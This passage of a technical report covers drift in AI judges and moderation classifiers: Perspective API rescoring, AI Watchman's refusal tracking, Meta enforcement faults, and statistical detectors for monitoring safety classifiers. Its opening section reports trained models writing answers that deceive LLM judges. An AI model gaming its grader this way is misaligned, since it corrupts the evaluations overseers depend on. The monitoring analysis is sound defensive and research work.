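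### One tool as labeller, filter and grader

The bias is harder to detect when the same model influences both training and evaluation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to label training data for smaller judges. These judges provided the rewards for training other models, which gpt-oss-120b then graded. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the trained models' rewards kept rising while their grades from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell, which exposed the problem.

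When the small judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the grades rose as well, but because the models wrote answers that deceive LLM judges. One of these models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1. Since GPT-4.1 is another OpenAI model, this doesn't show whether the answers would also deceive a judge from an unrelated family.

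Perspective API is the longest-running example of one tool in several roles. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 to score the toxicity of comments, retrained it several times without notice, and will close it at the end of 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, classified 223 papers by how they used it. In 29 it filtered the training data of language models, and in 61 it evaluated language models or their outputs. The circular use that they describe works as follows:

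1. Researchers label text with Perspective's scores, often counting anything above 0.7 as toxic, and train classifiers or text generators on the labels.
2. Developers remove text that Perspective flags from the data on which they train language models.
3. Researchers use Perspective, or a benchmark with labels from Perspective, to grade the resulting models.

Perspective flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often. Filtering training data with it therefore removes a disproportionate amount of this text, and models learn less about how its writers use language. Grading the models with Perspective can't reveal this loss, because Perspective also scores the wrongly removed text as toxic.

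Grading a classifier against the same Perspective labels can penalise improvement. Suppose Perspective mislabels 20% of a test set. A classifier that copies all of Perspective's labels scores 100%, although it is right only 80% of the time, while one that corrects every error scores 80%.

Hartmann and colleagues based their account of the loop on a literature review and did not measure how much error it adds. They propose keeping the measuring tool independent of the models it evaluates and using human labels for new evaluations where possible. Human labels can be hard to obtain. Wahi, who argues against letting a language model make the final decision, still used one to label 39 of the 54 code directories in a benchmark because there would otherwise have been no benchmark.

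## Recorded changes in moderation services

Drift in a company's private judge rarely becomes public. Changes in moderation services are recorded more often, because outsiders can resubmit the same text and users notice when posts or accounts disappear. Still, few cases are documented, and almost none include error rates from before and after the change.

### Perspective API's scores

The best-known case is Perspective API, Jigsaw's free toxicity scorer. In 2020, researchers used its scores to build RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web that developers use to test whether a language model continues them with toxic text. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the openings with Perspective in February 2023. The number that scored above 0.5, the usual cut-off for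 "toxic", had fallen by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper gives 49%, which doesn't match these counts.) Only 232 openings had moved from non-toxic to toxic, so about 10,300 must have moved the other way, for an overall flip rate of roughly 11%.

Jigsaw had an online group for announcing updates but had told users it could not announce them all. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the new scores. Retraining is the likely cause, but Jigsaw has not said which retraining changed the scores or why.

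The scores changed, but we can't tell from these counts whether they got worse, because nobody labelled the openings by hand. If all 10,300 openings that lost the toxic label were harmless, the old version's precision on this set was at most 53%, and the new version corrected a serious fault. If they were all toxic, the new version's recall is at most 53%. A mix of harmless and toxic openings is also possible. People's sense of what is toxic may also have shifted between 2020 and 2023, which would make some old and new scores correct for their time.

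The largest individual changes look like corrections. The score for an opening about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for several openings with obscene compound words rose from about 0.1 or 0.2 to well above 0.5. But these examples come from a list of the most extreme cases. Many of the openings that lost the toxic label contained words such as "black", "white" or "sex", and each of these changes could be either a corrected false alarm or a missed insult.

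The design of the dataset probably exaggerates the fall. It contains 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, selected by their old scores. Few sentences on the web score above 0.75, so the top quarter would have contained many of the old version's false alarms along with toxic text. A new version that made as many mistakes, but on different sentences, would give much of this group lower scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the full sentences, only 5,228 were still in the top quarter.

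Scores also fell on text that nobody had selected in this way. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had appeared only months earlier. Its toxicity measure was the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Rescoring the same saved text lowered this average from 33.2% to 23.6%. A rival method scored in 2023 could therefore have seemed to beat UDDIA's published result without producing less toxic text.

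Changes to Perspective also affected model rankings in HELM, a Stanford benchmark. HELM scored each model's outputs when it added that model, so its table mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of all 37 models in April 2023. On HELM's main measure, the share of outputs that count as toxic, 24 models changed rank, although only 13 had a different result. The rest moved because other models overtook them or fell behind. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 0.107 to 0.090 and climbed from 35th place to 23rd, while OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its result stayed at 0.101. Places 20 to 35 all lay between 0.086 and 0.107, so small changes could move models several places in that range, but the least toxic models hardly moved.

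Rescoring only the outputs creates another error. Studies often report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many keep the prompts' 2020 labels. The "toxic" group then includes thousands of prompts that now score as harmless, and these presumably lead to milder continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues found that models looked less toxic this way than when the same version scored both prompts and outputs.

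### What Perspective's closure does to old results

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw says it is ending the service because AI has advanced, demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and it wants to work on other problems. It is not offering users direct help with moving to another service.

Users could never call an earlier version of Perspective, so the 2020 scores were already impossible to reproduce. After the closure, the current scores will be too. Nobody will be able to score a new model on the same scale as the old ones or repeat Pozzobon and colleagues' comparison.

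Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They have not yet compared these with previously published scores, but researchers could do so to measure how far the scores for each dataset have moved. However, researchers can't use a single snapshot to date the changes or separate one retraining from another. The archive holds record identifiers instead of the texts, and some of the original posts may no longer be available. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the guidelines it gave its annotators. If it did, others could rerun old experiments and find out when the scores changed.

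Publishers that still screen comments with Perspective will have to change classifiers by a known date, when the service closes. They will also need to set new thresholds. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of comments with that score on a given site are toxic. A threshold of 0.7 on another classifier could block far more comments or far fewer.

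OpenAI's moderation endpoint is one possible replacement for Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues object that the model behind its "latest" alias may change as Perspective did, though users can delay the change by pinning the dated version.

### AI Watchman's repeated tests

Pozzobon and colleagues could compare only old scores with new ones. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test every week or two. They chose 421 social issues, 401 from the Pew Research Center's research topics and 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched each issue with up to ten Wikipedia pages and used a fixed version of each page. The resulting set has 3,121 different pages, some matched to several issues.

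OpenAI's moderation endpoint received the text of each page. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model received the same text with an instruction to repeat it, and the code counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I can't repeat" or a content error. The chat models are not classifiers, but their refusals also determine which text reaches a user.

| System | Runs | Items per run | Flagged or refused |
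|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation endpoint, older model | labelled July 2024 | 3,774 | 12 (0.3%) |
| Moderation endpoint, newer model | nine full runs, June 27 to September 1, 2025 | 3,774 | 89–90 (2.4%) |
| GPT-4.1 | August 18, 2025 | 2,650 | 95 (3.6%) |
| GPT-4.1 | August 26, 2025 | 3,774 | 183 (4.8%) |
| GPT-4.1 | September 1, 2025 | 3,774 | 194 (5.1%) |
| GPT-5 | August 15, 2025 | 3,774 | 29 (0.8%) |
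| GPT-5 | August 29, 2025 | 2,650 | 28 (1.1%) |
| GPT-5 | September 2, 2025 | 3,774 | 44 (1.2%) |

The endpoint's total barely changed in nine weeks, so the endpoint seems to have stayed constant between public updates. Verdicts can flip in opposite directions without changing the total, but few seem to have done so here. The endpoint's verdict changed at some point on 92 pages, which is roughly how many would change from the switch between the older model and the newer one alone.

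That switch is the clearest judge change in the data, and its cause is public. The newer model flagged more than seven times as many items from the same set. Whether the extra flags are mistakes depends on the standard used to judge them. Violence was the reason for 81.5% of the endpoint's flags. One flagged text described the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. OpenAI's violence category covers any content that depicts death or injury, so the flag fits the definition. It would still be of little use to a site that publishes biographies.

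The chat models were less consistent. GPT-4.1 refused 173 pages in some runs but not in others. GPT-5 did this with 62 pages, more than the 44 items it refused in its last run. DeepSeek did this with only 7 pages in English and 3 in Chinese.

Two changes on politically sensitive topics stood out, but each involved only a few pages. In one, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60% between August 18 and September 1. The topic has about ten pages, so refusals rose from about two pages to six. If four pages switched to refusal and none switched back, an exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The largest jump among 421 topics would also look striking by chance alone. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise. The refusals may also be due to the length of the pages rather than their subject, since GPT-4.1 cited text length in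 69.8% of its refusals across all topics.

On September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20% because it refused two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", with replies that cited procedural details and dosages. About a week later, GPT-4.1 refused three abortion pages, and Dai and colleagues sent it several prompts 100 more times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, but never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the scheduled runs. At a refusal rate of 75%, two single runs would give different results with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%, even if the model stayed the same.

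The reruns support a real change on one page, "Abortion". If GPT-4.1 had always refused that page 88% of the time, the probability of it not refusing in two earlier runs would have been 0.12², or about 1.4%. The reruns did not test the rise on GPT-5. Repetition is expensive, at about $55 for each full set of prompts on GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 on GPT-5, and AI Watchman normally sends each prompt only once per run.

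Dai and colleagues note that the rise on Israel coincided with ceasefire negotiations over Gaza, and the rise on abortion with a Texas bill against mailing abortion pills. The GPT-5 run with the abortion refusals ended on September 2, a day before the bill passed. OpenAI announced no policy change in either case. The political explanations are conjecture, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that random variation or unrelated updates could also explain the results.

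Counting refusals can also miss a change in how a model withholds text. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat the Wikipedia page on Taiwan. In April it replied with a different text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China", and AI Watchman's code would not count that as a refusal. GPT-5 often offers a summary or a redacted version instead of refusing outright, so its lower refusal rate overstates how much more text it repeats than GPT-4.1 does.

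### Faults at Facebook and Instagram

A platform's engineers can monitor effects that outsiders can't see. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) describes an internal report on a fault in Facebook's ranking system. Engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in users' feeds in October 2021. Facebook normally reduces the reach of accounts that repeatedly post misinformation, but views of their posts had risen by as much as 30%. The system was also failing to demote probable nudity and violence. The engineers could not find the cause at first, and the surge faded and returned several times before they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022.

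Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the incident and blamed a software bug. According to the internal documents, the bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. In its statement, Meta did not explain what the bug was or why the effect came so late.

Meta also disputed the scale of the failure. According to the internal report, it exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential risks. The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) quotes a company spokesman as saying that the failure affected "only a very small number of views" because most posts are never eligible for demotion. Both statements could be true if the first counts all views that the faulty system handled and the second counts only views of posts it should have demoted. Meta did not release the numbers needed to check this.

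Facebook's classifiers and fact-checkers may have judged the posts correctly throughout. The fault was in how the ranking system used their verdicts, so testing the classifiers on labelled posts would not have revealed it.

In 2025, Meta wrongly suspended several Facebook Groups, and users were the first to notice the fault. Meta accused one group, whose more than 680,000 members shared memes about bugs, of breaking its rules on dangerous organisations. The BBC's *Meta admits wrongly suspending Facebook Groups but denies wider problem* reports that the company acknowledged a "technical error". Meta also told the administrator of another group, with 3.5 million members, that its technology had made a mistake, but the cause of the automated fault is not on record.

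Many people also complained that Meta had banned their personal accounts by mistake, and blamed its AI. Slashdot's *What Made Meta Suddenly Ban Tens of Thousands of Accounts?* quotes a later BBC report that tens of thousands had complained over several months. Meta denied a wider problem, and the BBC had not verified the users' claims about AI when it reported the Groups error. There is no public evidence that a change in an automated system caused these bans. We also can't infer a higher error rate from the number of complaints without knowing how many accounts Meta suspended and how many complaints it usually receives.

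Another fault is known only from a sentence in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, a bug raised the number of false positives by more than 100% for "a very brief period". Meta gave no dates or counts and did not name the system involved.

A quarterly average can almost completely hide a fault like this. Suppose 90% of removals are normally correct, and false positives double for one week out of 13 while correct removals stay the same. Precision falls to 82% (90/110) that week, but only to 89.3% for the quarter.

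### Published error rates

Meta only recently began publishing its enforcement precision, the share of removals that are correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta calculates precision from human-labeled samples, and the measure covers most enforcement actions. Instagram's precision may have improved, but the 2025 figure is a lower bound, and Meta is still working to extend the measure to other parts of its platforms.

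Earlier claims of improvement were harder to interpret because they had no base rate. Social Media Today reported Meta's claim that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later put the reduction at more than 75%. Over the same period, Meta loosened its rules to allow more speech. Fewer mistakes could therefore reflect less enforcement, as Social Media Today points out. A platform that removes 75% fewer posts at the same precision also makes 75% fewer mistaken removals.

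Precision doesn't measure how much harmful content a platform misses. Meta's prevalence figures give some indication, because they estimate how much of what people see breaks the rules. But Meta has attributed changes in these figures to several causes.

| Content and platform | Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | Q3 to Q4 2025 | 0.19–0.20% → 0.15–0.16% | It adjusted its detection technology |
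| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | Q3 to Q4 2025 | 0.06–0.07% → 0.09–0.11% | New reviewer training and workflows changed how people labelled the samples |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | 0.15–0.16% → 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | 0.10–0.11% → 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |

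The first and last rows describe changes to the overseer, and the third describes an input shift. In the second row, the human labels changed, so the apparent rise does not necessarily mean that users saw more nudity. Some of the fall in nudity on Facebook reported in the last row could also come from a change in measurement. Meta announced in March 2026 that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this.

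None of the suspected regressions described here comes with absolute error rates from before and after the change. The closest thing to a proper comparison concerns an improvement. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed a standard information sheet for machine-learning models, compares versions 1 and 5 of Perspective's toxicity model on the same artificial sentences about different identities. Version 1 was poor at separating toxic from harmless sentences that contained "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual". In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" received a toxic score. Version 5, which Jigsaw had trained to reduce this bias, performed much more evenly across the identity terms. The comparison uses a variant of AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so a publisher that blocked every comment scoring above 0.7 could not have learned from it how many more or fewer mistakes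 the new version would make.

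## Statistical drift detectors from machine-learning operations

In several of these cases, users or outside researchers noticed the change first. Engineers who run machine-learning systems use drift detectors to try to catch changes sooner. These compare recent numbers from a system with earlier ones and raise an alarm when the difference is too large to be chance. Some detectors require people to label whether each verdict was wrong. Others use only the overseer's scores or the items themselves, which take almost no effort to collect.

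### Detectors that need labels

Write x_t = 1 if the t-th labelled verdict was wrong and 0 if it was right. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced, tracks the average of these values:

1. After i labelled items, compute the error rate p_i and its standard error s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i) / i).
2. Store the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest.
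3. Give a warning when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min.
4. Declare drift when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min.

DDM then retrains the model on the examples since the warning. A team with a prompted judge could inspect those examples instead.

DDM detects drift more slowly after a long stable period, because old items dilute the new ones. Suppose a classifier has been wrong on 100 of 1,000 labelled items, its lowest error rate so far. The drift level is then 12.8%, and if the true error rate doubles to 20%, DDM needs about 240 more labels to reach it. If the classifier had instead been wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 items, DDM would need about 640 more.

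Gama and colleagues tested DDM on artificial data in which every label arrived immediately. DDM cut a neural network's final error from 35.1% to 0.2% on one dataset with abrupt changes. On the dataset with gradual drift, the network's error fell only from 23.3% to 22.5%, but a decision tree's fell from 20.5% to 10.9%.

The Page-Hinkley test adds up deviations from the running average. After T items, compute

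m_T = Σ (x_t − x̄_t − δ), summed over t = 1 to T,

where x̄_t is the average of the first t values and δ is a small change that the team tolerates. The test raises an alarm when m_T exceeds its lowest value so far by more than λ. While the error rate is steady, each item lowers m_T by δ on average, so m_T stays near its minimum. When errors become more common, it climbs.

CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, sets δ to 0.005 and λ to 50 by default. If a classifier's error rate rises from 10% to 15%, m_T climbs by about 0.045 per item, so an alarm takes roughly 1,100 labels. At 300 notes a week, Netflix's raters would need almost four weeks to label that many. The test normally detects only a rising average, as *LE3D* (2022) notes, so a team that wants to detect a fall in quality scores has to reverse the sign of the scores first.

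In their survey of drift detection, Gama et al. (2013) describe Page-Hinkley as a variant of the CUSUM chart. CUSUM's running total cannot fall below zero: g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + x_t − δ), where x_t is here the deviation from the expected value. A related method, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), gives recent errors more weight and raises an alarm when the average rises too many standard deviations above normal.

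ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, adjusts the length of its own window. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it to keep the n most recent values and consider the ways of cutting them into an older part of n₀ values and a newer part of n₁. If the two averages differ by at least

ε = √(ln(4n/α) / 2m), where m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) and α sets the false-alarm level,

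ADWIN splits its window of recent results into an older and a newer part. If their error rates differ by more than a set bound, it reports a change and drops the older part. The window grows while nothing changes, so ADWIN can compare long stretches and detect gradual drift. But the bound requires either a large difference or many labels. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 labels in each part, the error rates must differ by 11 percentage points. To detect a difference of five points, each part needs about 5,500 labels. Practical versions often use a tighter bound that accounts for how much the values vary.

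Page-Hinkley and ADWIN accept any stream of numbers, so a team without labels can run them on the judge's scores. An alarm then shows only that the average score moved, not whether the judge or the product changed. If reviewers do provide labels, but only for flagged posts, the error stream contains false positives but no missed harm, so none of these detectors would catch the investment scams in the earlier example.

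### Detectors that need only scores or inputs

The population stability index (PSI) compares two histograms of scores. With r_i for the share of reference scores in bin i and c_i for the share of current scores,

PSI = Σ (c_i − r_i) ln(c_i / r_i).

Analysts often treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. These conventions suit safety classifiers badly, because most scores are low and the important ones are rare. Suppose a classifier flags everything above 0.5:

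| Score | Reference | This week |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 90% | 88% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 8% | 8% |
| above 0.5 | 2% | 4% |

The number of flags has doubled, but the population stability index (PSI) is only 0.014. Small samples can also make PSI high when there is no drift. With ten bins and 100 scores in each sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 × (1/100 + 1/100) = 0.18.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic does not need bins. It is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

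D = max |F_now(s) − F_ref(s)| over all scores s,

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. In the table, D is 0.02. With 1,000 scores in each sample, the usual 5% threshold is 0.061, so the test would miss the doubling. It would need about 9,200 scores in each sample. Simply comparing the two flag rates would give a p-value of about 0.01 with the original 1,000.

With 100,000 scores in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test would raise an alarm whenever its statistic D exceeded 0.006, however harmless the cause. LLM judges tend to give only a few different scores, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The usual KS threshold assumes that ties are rare, and with many ties it makes the test too cautious about raising an alarm.

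Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which testers used earlier to compare replies from two endpoints, can also compare the items that an overseer receives. The team converts each item into an embedding and measures the similarity of two embeddings u and v as

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart relative to σ. MMD then combines these similarities as before. To set a threshold, the team repeatedly shuffles reference items into two groups and records how large the statistic becomes by chance.

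Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), computed on embeddings, can detect a new topic even if the scores stay the same, but it can also respond to every news event. A change to the judge can't affect embeddings from a separate model, but if the embeddings come from the classifier itself, an update may change all of them without changing any verdicts.

A detector that compares only distributions of scores also misses errors that cancel out. If a new judge swaps the scores of 50 good answers and 50 bad ones, the histogram does not change. The toxicity classifier that Xin and colleagues tested on news comments came close to this. It missed more toxic comments, but its average score and the share of comments it flagged barely changed. As explained earlier, no detector that relies only on inputs and scores can reveal a pure standard change.

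### Choosing the reference window

Suppose a judge starts with an accuracy of 90% and loses half a percentage point a week, and the team labels 300 random verdicts each week. The difference between two weekly accuracies has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a test at the 5% level needs a difference of about 4.8 points. If the team compares each week only with the previous one, it would get an alarm in about 5.5% of weeks, against 5% if accuracy were constant. The judge would lose 20 points over 40 weeks without any single comparison giving the team a good reason to act.

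If the team compares every week with the launch week instead, the typical difference becomes significant after about 11 weeks. Gama et al. describe a fixed reference window and a sliding recent window as the typical arrangement, and warn that windowing may fail when a slow change lasts longer than the window.

A frozen reference also produces unnecessary alarms. Holiday films, a new product line or an election can move the scores away from their launch distribution while the judge remains just as accurate. If the difference persists, the alarm may keep sounding. Leong froze the reference in the benchmark described below but recommends a rolling one for long deployments with harmless drift. But a rolling reference can absorb harmful drift just as easily. A team could run both, and replace the frozen reference only after fresh human labels show that accuracy has not fallen.

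The size of the reference also affects detection. In one of Leong's tests, the share of shifted prompts in the stream gradually rose to 30%. A KS detector raised an alarm on 4 of 10 streams with 100 reference scores and on all 10 with 500.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the team runs it on an unchanged system. With 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

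1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

Tests on overlapping windows are not independent, so the figure differs, but repeated testing still causes many false alarms. Li found that a rolling test run at every new observation raised an alarm on 75% of streams without drift.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the tests, which leaves about 0.1% for each week. In the example with 300 labels, a weekly difference would then have to reach about 8.1 points instead of 4.8. The team also has to decide in advance how many tests it will run. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) compared corrections of this kind with a method based on betting. The betting method gave tighter bounds at every sample size considered and allowed checks after every observation.

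### E-processes

The betting method produces an e-process, the running measure of evidence introduced at the start of this report. Suppose a team wants to know whether a classifier's error rate has risen above 10%. An imaginary bettor starts with one dollar and bets on errors:

1. Before each label arrives, choose a stake λ between 0 and 10, using only past results.
2. Observe x, which is 1 if the verdict was wrong and 0 if it was right.
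3. Multiply the bettor's money by 1 + λ(x − 0.10).

With a stake of 1, a wrong verdict multiplies the money by 1.9 and a correct one by 0.9. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower error rate, the bettor loses on average. If the error rate has risen to 20%, the money typically grows by 4.5% per label and reaches 20 dollars after about 68 labels.

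Ville's inequality limits how often a bettor gets rich by luck. Let M_t be the bettor's money after t labels, with M_0 = 1. If M_t is never negative, and its expected next value never exceeds its current value whatever has happened so far, then

P(M_t ≥ c for some t) ≤ 1/c.

If the team raises an alarm at 20 dollars, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5%, even if it checks after every label for years.

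The guarantee holds only if the analyst chooses the stake before seeing the labels. The values also need a known range, because an unlimited loss could make the money negative. Finally, the chance of an error must stay at or below 10% at every step, given everything seen so far. A single bad day can violate this last condition even if the yearly average is fine, so an alarm does not prove that the decline will last.

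Finally, the 10% must be right. Leong simulated a similar betting test that monitored a classifier's average score, with a nominal 5% limit on false alarms. When the normal average was known, the test raised a false alarm on 0.0–0.8% of unchanged streams. The rate was 1.0–4.5% when Leong estimated the average from 500 scores, and 0.2–2.2% with 2,000 scores.

Small changes still take many labels to detect. If the error rate rises only to 12%, a bettor with a stake of 1 loses money. The best constant stake is about 0.22, and with it the bettor still needs about 1,400 labels to reach 20 dollars. Since nobody knows the size of the change in advance, practical methods adjust the stake based on past results or divide the money among several stakes.

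A long period without drift also delays detection here. After 300 labels at an error rate of 10%, a bettor with a constant stake of 1 typically has about a hundredth of a cent left. If the error rate then doubles, reaching 20 dollars takes about 280 labels, instead of the 68 needed without the quiet period. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure solves this by adding up the winnings of imaginary bettors who started at different times. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure with a guarantee that the average time to a false alarm is at least c steps. This is weaker than Ville's guarantee, since a false alarm will probably happen eventually.

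The same game works on scores without labels. The bettor ranks each new score among the earlier ones and converts the rank into a number p between 0 and 1. If every ordering of the items is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability, p is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The bettor can choose ε = −1 to bet on low values of p, 1 to bet on high ones, or 0 to sit out, and then multiply the money by 1 + ε(p − 0.5). The running total is called a conformal test martingale. A harmless change in the material also breaks exchangeability, so it can cause an alarm.

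### Leong's benchmark of safety classifiers

Leong tested how quickly a KS detector responds when the prompts reaching a safety classifier change. The test used two small models fine-tuned for the task, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two language models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one new kind. The detector compared the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of the same size from the start of the stream. Leong set each alarm threshold by running the detector on 50 streams without a shift.

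With 20 random seeds, this gave 800 runs. The detector raised an alarm in all of them, but Leong counted a run as a valid detection only if the alarm came after the shift began and a matching unshifted stream produced no alarm. By this rule, 694 runs (86.8%) were valid, and the other 106 failed because of false alarms. With a window of 100, valid alarms came an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift. The table gives the average delay over both window sizes.

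| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish prompts | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long multi-turn prompts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Known jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Adversarial suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The slowest kind of shift for DeBERTa was the fastest for Llama Guard, so a threshold or window that works for one classifier may not suit another.

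These results measure how well the detector catches a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. A perfect classifier would trigger the alarm by giving the new prompts much higher scores, while a classifier that had stopped recognising harm might score them like the old ones, without triggering the alarm.

Some of the new prompts were also faulty. The code truncated every text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless filler in 200 of the 300 long prompts. In a manual check, about 14–20% of the paraphrases were refusals by the model that was supposed to write them. Removing the refusals that Leong could identify made little difference in a small rerun.

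Slower shifts took longer to detect. When the new prompts entered DeBERTa's stream over 50 steps, a KS detector with a small reference needed 94 steps on average. When they entered over 200 steps, it needed 210 and missed the shift in one stream in ten. In a simulation where a constant share of scores was shifted, KS needed a share of 20% to detect the shift in at least 80% of streams. CUSUM and EWMA needed only 4%, but took more than 900 steps. They could still be worth using on a classifier that changes slowly, if they don't raise too many false alarms.

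Ordinary variety in the traffic made false alarms much more common. Leong mixed 3,768 prompts from general safety data, assistant conversations, code, creative writing and multi-turn chats, after removing any that DeBERTa flagged. The KS false-alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Leong did not run this test on the other classifiers. Setting the threshold on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM's results conflicted, with an alarm on every stream in one run and little change in the false-alarm rate in another.

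Leong also tried a betting test on score ranks, which needed no separate threshold for each classifier. It raised false alarms on at most 1% of unchanged streams, compared with 2.0–9.5% for the KS test. But it was less sensitive on the two larger classifiers. When the share of shifted scores rose to 30% over 50 steps, it detected the shift in 57% of Llama Guard streams and 77% of ShieldGemma streams, while KS detected it in all of them.

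### Reweighting old examples after an alarm

An alarm doesn't fix the classifier, so Leong tested a method that tries to adapt to drift without new labels. The method builds on conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of possible labels instead of one. A collection of labelled examples determines how large the sets must be to contain the correct label 90% of the time. If new items differ from those examples, the sets may contain the correct label much less often.

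The adaptation gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. The ideal weight for an example x is

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

Leong estimated these weights by training a simple classifier to distinguish old embeddings from new ones. For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the classifier separated the two groups perfectly, so every old example received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the method had almost no effect, and its output gave no indication that it had failed.

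For Llama Guard, the share of sets that contained the correct label fell from 89% to 17.5% when the paraphrases arrived, and reweighting raised it only to 19%. DeBERTa was the only classifier without this collapse, and reweighting raised its share from 39.5% to 78.5%.

The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 numbers each, which makes even small samples easy to separate. Compressing them to 32 numbers raised Llama Guard's share on the jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69% to 89.5%. Leong did not test compression on the other shifts. All the old examples were harmless and all the new ones were labelled harmful, a change the method wasn't designed to handle. Reweighting corrects for a new mix of inputs but can't supply examples of a missing label.

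### Monitoring errors instead of distributions

A team cares about errors more than about the shape of a histogram. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore harmless shifts and raise an alarm only when the risk, meaning the expected error or other loss, has risen by more than the team will tolerate. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Label a sample at launch and compute an upper bound U on the launch error rate.
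2. As new labels arrive, compute a lower bound L_t on the average error rate since launch. Build it so that it holds at every t at once, as an e-process allows.
3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + tolerance.

In the paper's simulation, a launch sample of 1,000 labels put U about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With that margin, if a judge had a measured error rate of 10% and the team tolerated a rise of 5 points, L_t would have to exceed 17.5% to trigger an alarm. The method still works when labels arrive late, and one version allows the error rate to drift in any pattern as long as the items are independent.

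Podkopaev and Ramdas also showed that the size of a shift is a poor guide to its harm. They distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and gave them to a model trained on clean images. Moving the digit within the image was arguably the mildest change to a human eye, but it was the only one that consistently caused an alarm.

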